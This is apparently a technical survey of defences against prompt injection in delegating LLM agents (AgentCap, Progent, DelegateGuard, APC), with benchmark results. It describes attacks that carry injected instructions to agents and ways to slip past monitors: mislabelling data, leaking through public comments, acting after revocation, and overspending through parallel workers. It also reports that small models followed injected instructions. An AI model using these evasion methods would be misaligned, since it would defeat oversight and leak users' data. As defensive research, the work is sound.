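AgentDojo has 97 user tasks across four environments and pairs each task with every attacker goal in the same environment. The first version had 629 pairs. *SecOPD* (2026) reports that the version Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao used has 949, including 560 for office work and 144 for banking. Ordinary code checks whether the agent completed the user's task and the attacker's goal, because an injected instruction might also fool a model acting as judge.

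*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) is a simpler test that combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. In each case, the agent receives a prepared tool response containing the attacker's instruction, and the test measures what the agent does next. For 30 of the instructions, such as unlocking the user's front door, the attack succeeds if the agent makes one harmful call. The other 32 are attempts to steal data, which succeed only if the agent both retrieves the data and sends it.

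Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao counted an attack as successful if the agent carried out the attacker's action. They measured utility as the share of user tasks that the agent completed:

| Benchmark and model | Attack success, without and with AgentCap | Utility under attack, without and with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63%, 5.09% | 73.61%, 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23%, 0.00% | 75.68%, 75.04% |
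| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24%, 8.63% | 74.10%, 69.92% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95%, 0.00% | 72.96%, 69.92% |

The first row understates AgentCap's benefit. Without AgentCap, the user's and attacker's success rates add up to 119%, so the agent did what both wanted in at least 19% of cases. With AgentCap, far fewer completed tasks can have included a successful attack.

The zeros for GPT-5.4 are harder to interpret because they depend partly on how the model behaved. With GPT-4o, some attacks succeeded because the attacker only wanted the agent to write something, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others used an argument that the policy didn't protect, or a field that nobody had labelled. The policies were apparently the same for both models, so these gaps were still there with GPT-5.4.

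AgentCap also blocked some legitimate work. Without any attack, GPT-4o completed three fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, and GPT-5.4 completed seven fewer.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each condition only once, so small differences may be due to chance. They also wrote the policies themselves, using the descriptions of the tools and the user tasks. They finished them before the tests and included no rules that match particular attack texts. But they knew all 97 tasks in advance, while a company writing a policy for its staff would have to guess what people will ask for.

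The AgentCap paper leaves adaptive attackers, who change their attacks to get around the defence, to future work. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that even a weak defence can easily stop any one fixed attack. Rewording an instruction wouldn't make account 9999 trusted, but an attacker who had seen the policy would look for tool arguments it doesn't protect.

### The comparison with Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that doesn't need a handwritten policy. A language model reads the user's request and writes rules about which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. As the agent learns more, the model can propose changes to the rules. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones didn't. If not, Progent applies the change. Otherwise the change needs approval, as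 6% of updates on AgentDojo did.

Shi and colleagues reported that Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo with GPT-4o from 39.9% to 1.0%, even when it approved every request for more access. They left out two attacker goals in the travel environment that try to steer the agent towards a different but genuine hotel, arguing that an attacker who controls the hotel information could simply change it.

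Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao put those two goals back when they tested Progent with GPT-4o. Progent's attack success rate was about the same as AgentCap's 5.09%. The two goals account for 40 of the 949 cases (4.2%), which could explain most of the difference from the 1.0% that Shi and colleagues reported.

The two systems differed more in how much work they allowed:

| System | Utility without attacks | Utility under attack |
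|---|---|---|
| AgentCap | 78.35% | 74.88% |
| Progent | 68.04% | 59.64% |

A model wrote Progent's policies during each task, and Progent often blocked legitimate calls because those policies allowed only values the model had predicted. The comparison is somewhat unequal because researchers prepared AgentCap's policies in advance.

AgentDojo may also make both systems look more practical than they are. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. It introduces a benchmark in which every task does, and outside content includes instructions the agent needs to follow. With GPT-4o and no attacks, Progent's utility on this benchmark was 6.67%, compared with 53.33% for an agent without a defence. Nobody has reported results for AgentCap on it, but AgentCap might struggle with tasks where a protected value,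 such as a new supplier's account number, appears only in outside content.

### Delegation tests and speed

Neither AgentDojo nor InjecAgent tests delegation, so the evidence for how AgentCap handles it comes from small scenarios written by AgentCap's designers. AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to expand delegated access or reuse it in an unrelated session. In another scenario, it blocked three malicious calls and let the intended work finish. A simpler defence that only limited the lifetime of access and the number of calls let eight calls through before reaching its limit.

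These tests help find bugs, but they mainly confirm that the code follows its own rules. None of them covers the case where a hidden instruction misleads a supervisor into delegating access that the rules permit.

Issuing a token took a median of 66.9 microseconds, verifying one took 79.9, and verifying a three-level chain took 151.4. These delays are negligible next to the time a language model needs to propose the call.

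### What a wrong policy lets through

AgentCap enforces whatever the policy says, including its mistakes:

| Mistake | What could get through |
|---|---|
| The policy doesn't protect an important argument. | A payment of €8,400 to the electricity company instead of €84. |
| Nobody labels a field that outsiders can write to. | A payment to account 9999, with the number taken from that field. |
| An attacker changes data in a trusted source. | A payment to a saved payee whose account number the attacker has replaced. |
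| A trusted source is out of date. | A payment to the electricity company's old account. |
| The policy doesn't exclude a dangerous combination. | An email that sends the confidential contract to an outside address. |
| The host application labels harmful calls as normal. | Further harmful calls, while the agent's trust score rises. |

The first mistake is in the sample banking policy, which protects only the recipient. Protecting the amount as well would block a payment whose amount appears only in untrusted text. But AgentCap's policy language has no field for a maximum payment, though ScopeGate offers one.

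AgentCap includes a program that checks a policy for errors before anyone uses it. In a customer-service policy with eight capabilities, it found that no agent could ever delete a customer record, because the policy barred an agent from holding the deletion capability and its prerequisite at the same time. The program can also find a missing exclusion between reading sensitive data and contacting outsiders, but it can't detect that an account number is out of date.

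## DelegateGuard: a monitor for delegated tasks and a proof of its limit

AgentCap's tokens each specify an action and a resource, and whoever writes the policy has to anticipate which pairs of permissions are dangerous, such as reading a confidential contract and sending email. DelegateGuard instead lists allowed destinations in each grant, so an agent with access to the contract may send its text only to those places. Delegation can shorten the list but never extend it. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues describe this monitor in *DelegateGuard* and prove that no monitor of its kind can stop every leak.

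Their main example is nearly the same as the contract case, except that the hidden line is an instruction to send only the restrictive covenants to an outside web address.

### Grants for the orchestrator and the worker

A trusted component called the adapter turns the user's task into a first grant, and the orchestrator derives the worker's grant from it. Each has seven fields, shown here with made-up depths:

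| Field | Orchestrator's grant | Worker's grant |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | orchestrator | worker |
| Purpose | `contract.summarize` | `contract.summarize/format` |
| Data labels | `contract.confidential` | `contract.confidential` |
| Operations | read, transform, transmit, delegate | transform, transmit |
| Sinks | `user.response`, `internal` | `user.response` |
| Remaining depth | 1 | 0 |
| Revoked | no | no |

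A label marks a kind of data. A sink is anywhere data can go, including an email, a web address, shared memory or another agent. Purposes work like file paths, so `contract.summarize/format` is within `contract.summarize`. This worker only formats text it has received. It would also need `read` if it had to open the contract and check its headings.

The monitor keeps the grants in a table, and each agent holds an unforgeable identifier for its own. To derive a child grant from a parent, an agent has to satisfy five conditions:

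```
purpose(child)       is within     purpose(parent)
labels(child)        ⊆             labels(parent)
operations(child)    ⊆             operations(parent)
sinks(child)         ⊆             sinks(parent)
depth(child)         <             depth(parent)
```

The parent must also be active and have a depth above zero. If the orchestrator follows the hidden line and tries to give the worker a grant that includes `external.webhook`, the monitor rejects the grant because the orchestrator's own grant doesn't include that sink.

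The monitor then checks each operation that would move data:

```
def authorize(c, action):
    require action.actor == c.holder
    require action.purpose is within c.purpose
    require action.operation in c.operations
    require action.labels ⊆ c.labels
    require action.sink in c.sinks
    require c and all its ancestors are active
    permit
```

Suppose the worker obeys the hidden line and tries to send the covenants to the webhook. The first four checks pass but the fifth fails, so the monitor denies the request and logs the reason. The worker can still send the formatted summary to the user, so the attack needn't interrupt the job.

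The first check stops the worker from using the orchestrator's identifier if the worker obtains it. This check depends on the framework to distinguish between its agents and identify to the monitor which one is making the request. Workers must also have no way to connect to outside services except through the monitor, so Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend network rules that stop workers from opening their own connections.

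A grant names kinds of data, not individual files. If every contract in the store has the label `contract.confidential`, a worker with `read` access could open them all. AgentCap's fixed resources are stricter in this respect.

The monitor also checks labels and sinks separately. Suppose the orchestrator has to send the summary to the user and the signing date to a public calendar. One grant with both labels and both sinks would also let it send the confidential clauses to the calendar. To prevent this, the adapter would have to issue two grants, one for each pair of label and sink.

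### A worker that wakes after the user cancels

Many frameworks put delegated tasks in a queue, so a worker may start after the user has given up on the job:

```
09:14:30   orchestrator   delegate   to worker                       allowed
09:14:40   (the user cancels, and the runtime revokes the first grant)
09:16:05   worker         transmit   summary to user.response        denied: revoked
```

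The worker's request would have passed a minute and a half earlier. Revoking a grant also revokes every grant derived from it, and `authorize` checks the ancestors again anyway. Horton's stubs, by contrast, keep working after the store shuts off the agent that introduced their holder. When a task is cancelled, the user presumably wants the derived grants revoked too.

But cancelling a task doesn't necessarily revoke anything. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* extension, a server has to acknowledge a cancellation but doesn't have to stop the work. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) cancelled runs in six agent frameworks while a tool was still working. In all five Python frameworks, including LangGraph and CrewAI, a tool on a separate thread finished its action after the caller had seen the cancellation. In LangGraph's JavaScript version, this happened even without a separate thread.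 DelegateGuard therefore needs the framework to call `revoke` whenever a user cancels.

A request that has already passed the check is harder to stop. DelegateGuard's safety property requires every grant in the chain to be active when the data moves, but the monitor checks slightly earlier, when the agent makes the request. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a similar monitor, Portico, which withdraws a coding agent's access to a file once the subtask that needed it is over. Portico rejected all ten attempts to reuse withdrawn access, and a version without revocation permitted all ten. Those tests handled one request at a time. Santos-Grueiro notes that with concurrent requests, the monitor has to process them in a strict order or check again immediately before the action; otherwise, revocation stops only new requests.

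A second check in the monitor doesn't help if the task has already sent work to another company's service. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives a counterexample in which a task puts a message in a remote queue and makes a reservation with a provider. The user then cancels, the token becomes invalid, and the local process exits, but a remote worker can still pick up the message and complete the reservation.

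Their remedy is a "fence" at each service that can carry out an action, which makes the service refuse anything that relies on the revoked grant. In their tests, a scheduled action still went through in both runs that used only a cancellation, and in one run that stopped new grants but had no fence. The fence blocked the action in both runs that had one. If a service can neither report its pending work nor refuse it, the protocol returns "indeterminate" instead of reporting that the task has stopped.

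Cascades can also remove too much access. Suppose two orchestrators use the same worker and one withdraws its delegation. A cascade that cuts off the worker and every agent below it would disrupt the other orchestrator's job. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) replayed 25 combinations of LangGraph workflow and input, and in 13 of them an agent had more than one delegator.

Liu and colleagues would revoke only the agents that lose their last path to an original grant. If reach(G) is the set of agents with such a path in delegation graph G, then withdrawing delegation e should revoke

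reach(G) \ reach(G without e).

If both orchestrators withdraw at once, the system has to remove both delegations before it computes whether the worker still has access. Neither withdrawal alone cuts off the worker, so a system that evaluated each one separately and combined the results would leave the worker with access but no delegator.

DelegateGuard partly avoids the problem because its cascade follows grants rather than agents. The shared worker would have two grants, and losing one would leave the other intact. But if the worker had brought in a checker under the first grant, revoking that grant would end the checker's access even if the second grant could have covered it. That is sensible if the checker was working only on the cancelled job, but inconvenient if the worker used it for both jobs.

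The opposite error can happen between companies. Liu and colleagues show that a cascade limited to one company's records misses agents further down the chain at another company. DelegateGuard has a single table of grants, so it would reach those agents only if their requests also went through its monitor.

### Forty-five attacks and their controls

Tran-Truong and colleagues built their tests from five office workflows, each with one permitted destination:

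| Workflow | Protected data | Permitted sink |
|---|---|---|
| Email triage | private email thread | reply to the user |
| Scheduling | list of attendees | internal calendar |
| Contract summary | confidential clauses | reply to the user |
| Code review | undisclosed vulnerability | review comment in the repository |
| Customer follow-up | customer record | internal note |

Each attack planted the attacker's instruction in a tool's output, in shared memory or in a message from another agent. The instruction told the agent to send data to an outside sink, to give a delegate more access than the agent itself had, or to act after revocation. This makes 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 attacks. Each has a control in which the worker makes the legitimate transmission, so a monitor that blocked everything would fail all the controls.

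With scripted requests, DelegateGuard blocked all 45 attacks and allowed all 45 controls. Tran-Truong and colleagues acknowledge that this result holds by construction, because every attack breaks a rule that the monitor checks. In a run over 517,401 emails from the energy company Enron, the monitor allowed every reply to the user and blocked every attempt to use the webhook. This result also holds by construction. The monitor doesn't read the emails, so the run mostly shows that the software can repeat the same comparison at that scale.

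They then gave the attacks to two small language models. Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's action in 42 of 45 cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 44. DelegateGuard blocked every one, which its design again guaranteed, but the test does show that these models can't be relied on to refuse. Stronger models may do much better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted all 120 injections in the TACIT tests without TACIT's protection. A monitor is still useful with stronger models because its decisions don't change when a company switches models.

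The third study let Qwen agents exchange several messages. It covered the five workflows, three arrangements of agents and three places to plant the instruction, with 45 attacked runs and 45 controls. If the monitor denied a request, the agent could revise its plan once. In one email run, the agent responded to a denial by requesting the same webhook again.

Of the 45 attacked runs, 38 leaked without the monitor and nine leaked with it. All 45 control runs finished their task with the monitor on. The nine leaks that occurred with the monitor were all in code review, where the permitted sink is a comment that outsiders can read.

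Exactly nine of the attacked runs were code reviews, so all nine leaked. The remaining leak rate of 20% therefore reflects the choice of workflows, since one in five had a public sink. A company whose agents post most of their work in public could expect a much higher rate.

A scripted version with 450 runs had the same remaining rate, compared with 73% without a defence. When the researchers connected the monitor to LangGraph and tried four models, between 11% and 20% of attacks leaked, all through the code-review comment. The monitor took one or two microseconds per decision.

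### Attacks that stay within the grant

An attacker who knows the rules would try to stay inside them. Tran-Truong and colleagues wrote 26 such attacks in six families. Two families are controls that openly ask for a forbidden sink or for more access. In the others, the worker:

- invents a purpose that begins with the permitted one;
- sends secret data but declares that it has no labels;
- leaves the secret in shared memory for a second compromised agent to send;
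- puts the secret in a permitted sink that outsiders can see.

An attack counted as a leak if secret content reached a place the attacker could observe. They compared five treatments:

| Defence | Leaks in 26 attacks | Controls blocked, of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 |
| Fixed list of permitted sinks | 3 | 0 |
| Rules for which labels may reach which sinks | 3 | 0 |
| Content check | 0 | 4 |
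| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 |

Invented purposes didn't help the attacker, because the labels and sinks stayed the same. Shared memory didn't help either, because the second agent had no outside sink to send the secret to. All three leaks were in code review.

On this measure, DelegateGuard did no better than a fixed list of sinks. It did better in ten further cases, all of which it denied and the fixed list allowed. In five, a worker made an otherwise legitimate transmission after the user had cancelled. In the other five, a worker sent the wrong kind of data to a permitted sink. The first five results follow from the design, because a fixed list cannot represent a cancellation. The other five depend on accurate labels, which are a weak point.

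The results were similar on a larger set of 93 attacks, with nine leaks for DelegateGuard and twelve for the list. When the researchers added three more workflows with visible sinks, DelegateGuard leaked in 36 of 84 attacks. These leaks all disappeared when the researchers treated every permitted sink as internal.

### Proposition 1

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that this gap follows from the information their monitor uses, not from a bug. Their Proposition 1 covers any monitor M that decides each request from its holder h, purpose p, operation o, labels L, sink s and lineage ℓ, without considering the content x or how much of it there is. If an active grant permits sink s and outsiders can see what arrives there, then there is an execution in which M lets arbitrary secret content out through s.

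The proof is short:

1. Because the grant permits s, there is a harmless request with content x₀ that the monitor allows, so M(h, p, o, L, s, ℓ) = permit.
2. Replace x₀ with a secret x₁ and leave everything else unchanged. M receives the same inputs, so it gives the same answer.
3. The request goes through, and an outsider reads x₁ at s.

In code review, the worker has permission to post comments. The monitor can't distinguish a comment that suggests a clearer variable name from one that explains how to exploit the undisclosed vulnerability. The same argument applies to an attenuated token that lets the worker post a comment but doesn't constrain its text.

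Step 2 relies on an unstated assumption that the labels stay the same when the content changes. This is true if the worker labels its own messages. If a reliable component labelled them instead, a secret from the payroll folder would have a payroll label, and the monitor could refuse to send it. The worker could then leak only secrets whose labels were already in its grant. The claim of "arbitrary secret content" is therefore too strong for a system with accurate labels.

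Even accurate labels wouldn't have prevented the leak in the code-review workflow. Its grant includes the label for undisclosed vulnerabilities because the worker has to review them, and the only sink it permits is the public comment. Removing the label from the grant would stop the leak, but if the worker's comments inherited the label, it would also stop a worker that had read the vulnerability from posting a harmless comment.

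### What a content check blocks

The content check in the comparison looked for a marker the researchers had planted in the secret data and blocked any transmission that contained it. It stopped every leak, but it also blocked four of the five controls, because those tasks were meant to deliver protected data to someone entitled to it. For example, a user who asks for a summary of a confidential contract should receive confidential text. In the 450-run test, workflows with this check completed only 20% of their harmless tasks.

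The two defences' errors hardly overlap. DelegateGuard's leaks went to a public comment, while the four blocked controls went to the user or to internal records. Adding a content check to DelegateGuard only at public sinks should therefore stop all 26 attacks without blocking any of the five controls. Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend this combination but leave building it to future work.

It would be less reliable outside the benchmark, where nobody plants a marker in the secret. A worker could describe the vulnerability in other words, or spell it out in the first letters of a bland comment.

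Other designs make the release of protected data a separate decision, called declassification. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a second language model sees only the protected records and the proposed message, and classifies the message as safe or blocked. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) instead uses trusted code, which releases narrow values such as a file path or an item from a fixed list. *Agent libOS* (2026) can ask a person to approve a release. The approval includes a hash of the exact content and its destination, and it works only once.

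Proposition 1 doesn't apply to these checks because they depend on the content, but they have other weaknesses. The second model can make mistakes, and a free-text review comment doesn't fit easily into a list of narrow values. A person's approval would suit code review best, provided the person reads the comment and recognises the vulnerability in it.

### Who assigns the labels

*DelegateGuard* is inconsistent about where labels come from. In the architecture it describes, the labels are assigned by connectors, the trusted components that fetch data from the mailbox or the document store, and an agent can't remove a label by declaring that it isn't there. In the adaptive attacks, however, the monitor relies on labels that the untrusted agent declares, and dropping them is one of the six families of attack.

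The two accounts may describe different moments. A connector can label the contract when the orchestrator fetches it. The worker then writes new text based on the contract, and something has to decide which labels that text gets. Tran-Truong and colleagues say the prototype assumes labels survive such transformations, but the monitor has no mechanism to ensure that they do.

The label rule also favours an agent that lies. A request passes if its labels are a subset of those in the grant, and the empty set is a subset of every set, so an agent always does at least as well by declaring no labels. The adapter is supposed to stop unlabelled data from going to external sinks by default, but the printed rule doesn't include this condition.

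In the comparison with the fixed list, DelegateGuard denied the five transmissions of the wrong data because their labels were accurate. If the workers could choose their own labels, as in the adaptive attacks, they would leave off the forbidden label and all five would go through. DelegateGuard would still block the five late transmissions, any attempt to delegate more access, and the outside webhook, because those checks don't depend on labels.

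*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* tracks protected data in the system around the model, where the attacker can't alter the record. A simple version for the contract case would label everything the worker writes after reading the contract. No label would be lost, but even a message asking the orchestrator which font to use would be marked confidential, so someone would need to be able to remove labels. In *Agent libOS*, lowering a label requires a separate capability, which the model's ordinary memory tools can't request.

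### One needless sink

The monitor enforces the first grant whether or not it is sensible. To see how much this matters, Tran-Truong and colleagues kept the monitor fixed and ran the 45 attacks and 45 controls with eleven versions of the adapter's output:

| Adapter's output | Attacks that succeeded | Controls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Only what the task needs | 0 | 0 |
| One extra external sink | 30 | 0 |
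| Labels missing | 0 | 0 |
| Labels missing, and one extra external sink | 30 | 0 |
| Extra labels, an extra operation or extra depth (tested separately) | 0 | 0 |
| A wrong label that the grant also uses | 0 | 0 |
| A wrong label that the grant doesn't include | 0 | 45 |
| No permission to transmit | 0 | 45 |
| A broader purpose | 0 | 45 |

The extra sink was a webhook added for convenience. Adding it let through all the attacks except the 15 that acted after revocation. The rule that delegates can only narrow their access didn't help, because a worker's grant can include the webhook if the first grant does. The test is a worst case in one respect, since the extra sink was the one the attacks targeted. An extra sink that only the company could read would do less damage.

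Most other mistakes either had no effect or stopped legitimate work, which people would notice quickly. A needless sink is more dangerous because every control still passes. Extra labels and missing labels were harmless in this test because the attacks needed an outside sink, but either mistake could expose data in a workflow with a public sink.

With a broader purpose, the monitor blocked every control, even though the rule for purposes should make a broader one permit more. The monitor probably treated the narrower purposes as unrelated because their strings didn't begin with the broad purpose's string.

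Tran-Truong and colleagues propose that the adapter start from a minimal template for each workflow and add an external sink only if the user confirms it or a company rule allows it. They also want a signed log of the grants the adapter issues. A user in a hurry might still confirm the webhook, and the monitor would then allow the contract to be sent there, but the log would show where the permission came from.

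## Agentic Principal Chain: limits on combinations of permitted actions

An agent that may read confidential files and send email can leak a file without exceeding either permission. DelegateGuard can prevent this by leaving outside addresses out of the agent's grant, but that doesn't work if the agent has to write to outsiders for other work. An AgentCap policy can forbid the combination, but an agent might get around that by letting the first token expire before it requests the second.

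*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes the Agentic Principal Chain (APC), a model for allowing or refusing each request based partly on what has already happened in the session. For example, if any agent in the delegation chain has read a file, a gateway in front of the tools can refuse a later email to an outsider, whichever agent tries to send it.

### One delegation

When a user starts a task, trusted infrastructure creates a signed record containing the user's permissions, a budget and a description of the task. The gateway holds this record and narrows it at each delegation. In Niyikiza's draft, the delegating agent writes and signs the narrower token itself.

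The permissions take the form of a scope, S = (R, A, D, X), where:

- R is the set of resources the agent may use;
- A is the set of action types, such as `read` or `send_external`;
- D is the set of data classes, such as confidential;
- X is the set of forbidden combinations, each a pair of action types that must not both occur in one session.

Suppose the orchestrator from the contract example delegates to a formatting worker. The company has also defined a general scope for formatters, which lets them email finished documents to an outside printer. The gateway combines the two scopes:

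| | Orchestrator | Formatters in general | This worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | contract, template, mail server | contract, style guide, mail server | contract, mail server |
| A | `read`, `write`, `send_external` | `read`, `delete`, `send_external` | `read`, `send_external` |
| D | public, internal, confidential | internal, confidential | internal, confidential |
| X | `read` with `send_external` | `read` with `delete` | both pairs |

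The gateway intersects the first three sets, so the worker gets only what both scopes allow. It takes the union of the forbidden pairs, because adding prohibitions restricts the worker further. If it intersected the pairs too, the worker would have no forbidden pairs, even though each scope had one. The ban on `read` with `delete` has no effect here, since this worker can't delete anything.

The worker may now read the contract or email an outsider, but not both. It also can't send the email if the orchestrator has done the reading:

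```
09:14:02   orchestrator   read            contract          allowed
09:14:33   worker         send_external   outside address   denied: read + send_external
```

The gateway keeps one history for the whole session, so the orchestrator can't get around the rule by reading the contract and passing the text to the worker.

The rule can block harmless actions, though, because its pairs have no order. An agent that emails an outsider can't read a file afterwards, even though the email can't have contained a file that nobody had opened. Muruaga's procedure also gives each tool exactly one action type, so if `read_file` counts as `read`, opening a public price list blocks outside email just as opening the contract does.

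Some attacks involve three or more actions. For example, an agent could read the contract, write its text to another file and then send that file to a colleague who shouldn't have it. Forbidding each pair of those actions would block a lot of ordinary work, so the gateway can also forbid an ordered sequence of three or more. It refuses the action that would complete the sequence, even if the agent has done other things in between.

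### What the gateway checks

A request has to pass six checks:

| Check | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Identity | The caller is a known member of the delegation chain. |
| Scope | The scope covers the action, the action completes no forbidden combination, and the budget covers it. |
| Context | The request belongs to this task and policy version. |
| Approval | If the action's impact score is above a threshold, the caller has a single-use approval for exactly this action. |
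| Evidence | The audit store is reachable. |
| Intent | The action fits the task declared at the start. |

The audit store records each action the gateway allows, including which agent acted and under what scope. The entries form a hash chain, and Muruaga recommends periodically publishing the latest hash elsewhere so that a loss of the newest entries can be detected.

Muruaga proves that the check on pairs is sound if the list is complete, the list stays the same during the session, and the gateway decides requests one at a time. A complete list includes at least one pair of actions required for each outcome the company wants to prevent. Once one action of that pair is in the history, the gateway refuses the other, so the outcome can't occur.

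Sometimes the user wants a forbidden combination of actions, such as having a summary of the contract emailed to an outside lawyer. The task description can exempt the pair before the session starts, and the model cannot influence this exemption. But the exemption applies to the action types, so the rule no longer blocks an email to the attacker either. The company then has to rely on the other checks, such as a limit on permitted resources. None of them evaluates the content of messages, so Proposition 1 in *DelegateGuard* also applies to APC.

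### Budgets and reachable damage

Each agent also has a budget that limits delegation depth, irreversible actions, data sensitivity, combinations across domains, computing cost and "blast radius" (a running total of potential damage). A delegate's limits cannot exceed its delegator's.

For the blast radius, the company scores each resource from 0 to 1. By default, 40% of the score depends on how many people or systems the resource affects, 40% on how hard the damage would be to undo, and 20% on how sensitive the data is. Muruaga gives these examples:

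| Resource | Score |
|---|---|
| A user's calendar entry | 0.14 |
| Shared team document | 0.40 |
| Customer's personal record | 0.72 |
| Email to an outsider | 0.78 |
| Production database | 0.88 |

An agent can reach a resource if its scope includes the resource and the score fits within what remains of its budget:

reach(p) = {r in R(p) : score(r) ≤ ceiling(p) − spent(p)}.

Muruaga's monotonicity theorem is that a delegate's reach is always a subset of its delegator's. The proof for an orchestrator and a worker has five steps:

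1. R(worker) ⊆ R(orchestrator), because the gateway intersects the scopes.
2. ceiling(worker) ≤ ceiling(orchestrator), because ceilings can't rise.
3. spent(worker) ≥ spent(orchestrator), because the worker inherits what the orchestrator has already spent.
4. By steps 2 and 3, the worker has no more budget left than the orchestrator.
5. Any resource that the worker can reach is therefore in the orchestrator's scope and within its remaining budget.

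The same argument covers each later delegation.

The proof fails without step 3. Suppose the orchestrator has a ceiling of 1.20 and has used a team document and a calendar entry, which cost 0.54. The worker's ceiling is 0.84, following Muruaga's default of 70% of the delegator's. If both agents' scopes include everything in the table above, they can reach the following:

| | Ceiling | Spent | Left | Within reach |
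|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 1.20 | 0.54 | 0.66 | calendar entry, team document |
| Worker that inherits spending | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.30 | calendar entry |
| Worker that starts from zero | 0.84 | 0 | 0.84 | calendar entry, team document, customer record, outside email |

A worker that started from zero could open a customer record that the orchestrator could no longer open, so an orchestrator near its limit could regain access by delegating.

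After the worker inherits the orchestrator's total at delegation, the gateway must also add whatever the orchestrator uses later to the worker's total. Otherwise, if the orchestrator opens another team document after delegating, it has 0.26 left while the worker still has 0.30, and the theorem no longer holds.

### Workers that run in parallel

The theorem compares each delegate only with its own delegator, so the workers' combined budgets can exceed the orchestrator's, as call limits can in AgentCap. Five workers with 0.30 each would all satisfy the theorem, but together they could spend 1.50 when the orchestrator had only 0.66 left.

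Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, illustrate the same problem with a shopping agent that has permission to buy one item. It delegates to two agents, each with a limit of one, and together they buy two. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) requires the budgets of parallel delegates to add up to no more than their delegator has left, which would prevent this.

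Rules that forbid pairs of actions can fail in a similar way. Suppose a company forbids any session from both adding a supplier and paying one. Two workers in the same session make these requests at the same moment. If the gateway checks both requests before it records either, it finds no conflict and allows both.

This is why Muruaga's proof assumes that the gateway decides requests one at a time, which the paper calls serialized admission. A gateway could do it like this:

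```
def admit(session, agent, action):
    with lock(session):                       # other requests wait here
        require action is within scope(agent)
        require action completes no forbidden combination in session.history
        require session.spent + score(action) <= ceiling(agent)
        session.history.append(action.type)
        session.spent += score(action)
    run(action)
```

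This sketch leaves out the other checks. It uses one spending total for the whole session, which also solves the problem with the five workers, because each worker's spending reduces what the others have left.

Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, gave three parallel workers a shared budget that could not cover all three. Without a lock, the workers overspent in all 30 trials because each checked the budget before any had recorded its spending. They never overspent when a lock was used. Khan found the same fault in 11 reported cases from real agent software.

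A lock also makes requests wait. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, point out that one lock for a whole system delays unrelated operations, so they lock only the budget or other shared record that a request depends on. In APC, a lock for each session would delay only that session's agents. The wait should be short, since all six checks take a median of about 0.05 milliseconds and the gateway can release the lock before the tool runs. But Muruaga timed requests one at a time, so the figure doesn't measure how the gateway performs with many agents at once.

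A lost reply can still cause overspending. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which workers A and B share a budget for two payments, one each. B makes its payment. A sends a payment request, but the reply never arrives, so the system assumes that A has failed and refunds its share. B spends the refund, and then A's original payment goes through, bringing the total to three. Zhu and Wang would keep A's share reserved until the payment service confirms what happened, however long that takes.

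### Tests with inserted attack calls

Muruaga's evaluation has 3,154 instances, but they come from six sets of tests that measure different things:

| Tests | Instances | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation scenarios | 99 | whether the rules work across chains of 2 to 8 hops |
| InjecAgent | 1,054 | whether the rules allow a given attack call |
| Agent Security Bench (ASB) | 400 | the same, for a different set of attack tools |
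| AgentDojo, user tasks | 949 | how much legitimate work the agent completes |
| AgentDojo, inserted attacks | 609 | whether attacks succeed when the model is fully compromised |
| Muruaga's own attacks | 43 | attempts to get around each check, with legitimate requests for comparison |

All 99 delegation scenarios gave the expected result, but the published list of what they cover doesn't mention parallel workers.

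The 609 inserted attacks are the most informative about security. In an ordinary test, an attack may fail because the model ignores it. Muruaga removed that possibility by taking the attacker's tool call from AgentDojo's reference solution and inserting it directly after the agent's first legitimate call. An attack succeeded if AgentDojo's checking code found that the attacker's goal had been achieved:

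| Attack | Success without APC | Success with APC |
|---|---|---|
| Exfiltration: sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the environment and tool | 0% |
| Destruction: deleting files or emails, or removing users | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulation: changing bookings, calendars or scheduled payments | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Some attacks failed even without APC, for example because the agent hadn't yet fetched the data that the inserted call needed.

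Forbidden combinations stopped most of the exfiltration, while the intent check accounted for the reductions in destruction and manipulation. The zeros for exfiltration follow largely from the design, because an agent's first call is often a read, and the gateway refuses any outgoing message after that. Muruaga also wrote the rules separately for each environment. The result therefore shows that a short list of three to seven forbidden pairs and two to eight longer sequences per environment can cover this benchmark's attacks. It is weaker evidence of protection against attackers who spread their calls over many turns or change tactics after a denial.

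It is also unclear how much forbidding combinations adds to a good policy for individual calls. Muruaga compared APC with an earlier version of Progent that used handwritten policies. In the environments where they could be compared, no attack succeeded against either system, and Progent's user task completion rate was 1.6 percentage points higher on average.

### Legitimate work that APC blocked

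To measure the downside, Muruaga ran each of 949 pairs of user tasks and injected instructions three times with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the strict setting, the gateway denied every action that needed a person's approval. In the interactive setting, a simulated person approved any action that passed all other checks.

| Environment | Tasks completed without APC | Strict | Interactive |
|---|---|---|---|
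| Office work | 96.2% | 81.5% | 86.7% |
| Banking | 68.8% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Travel | 59.8% | 55.7% | 60.0% |
| Slack | 73.0% | 56.5% | 60.0% |

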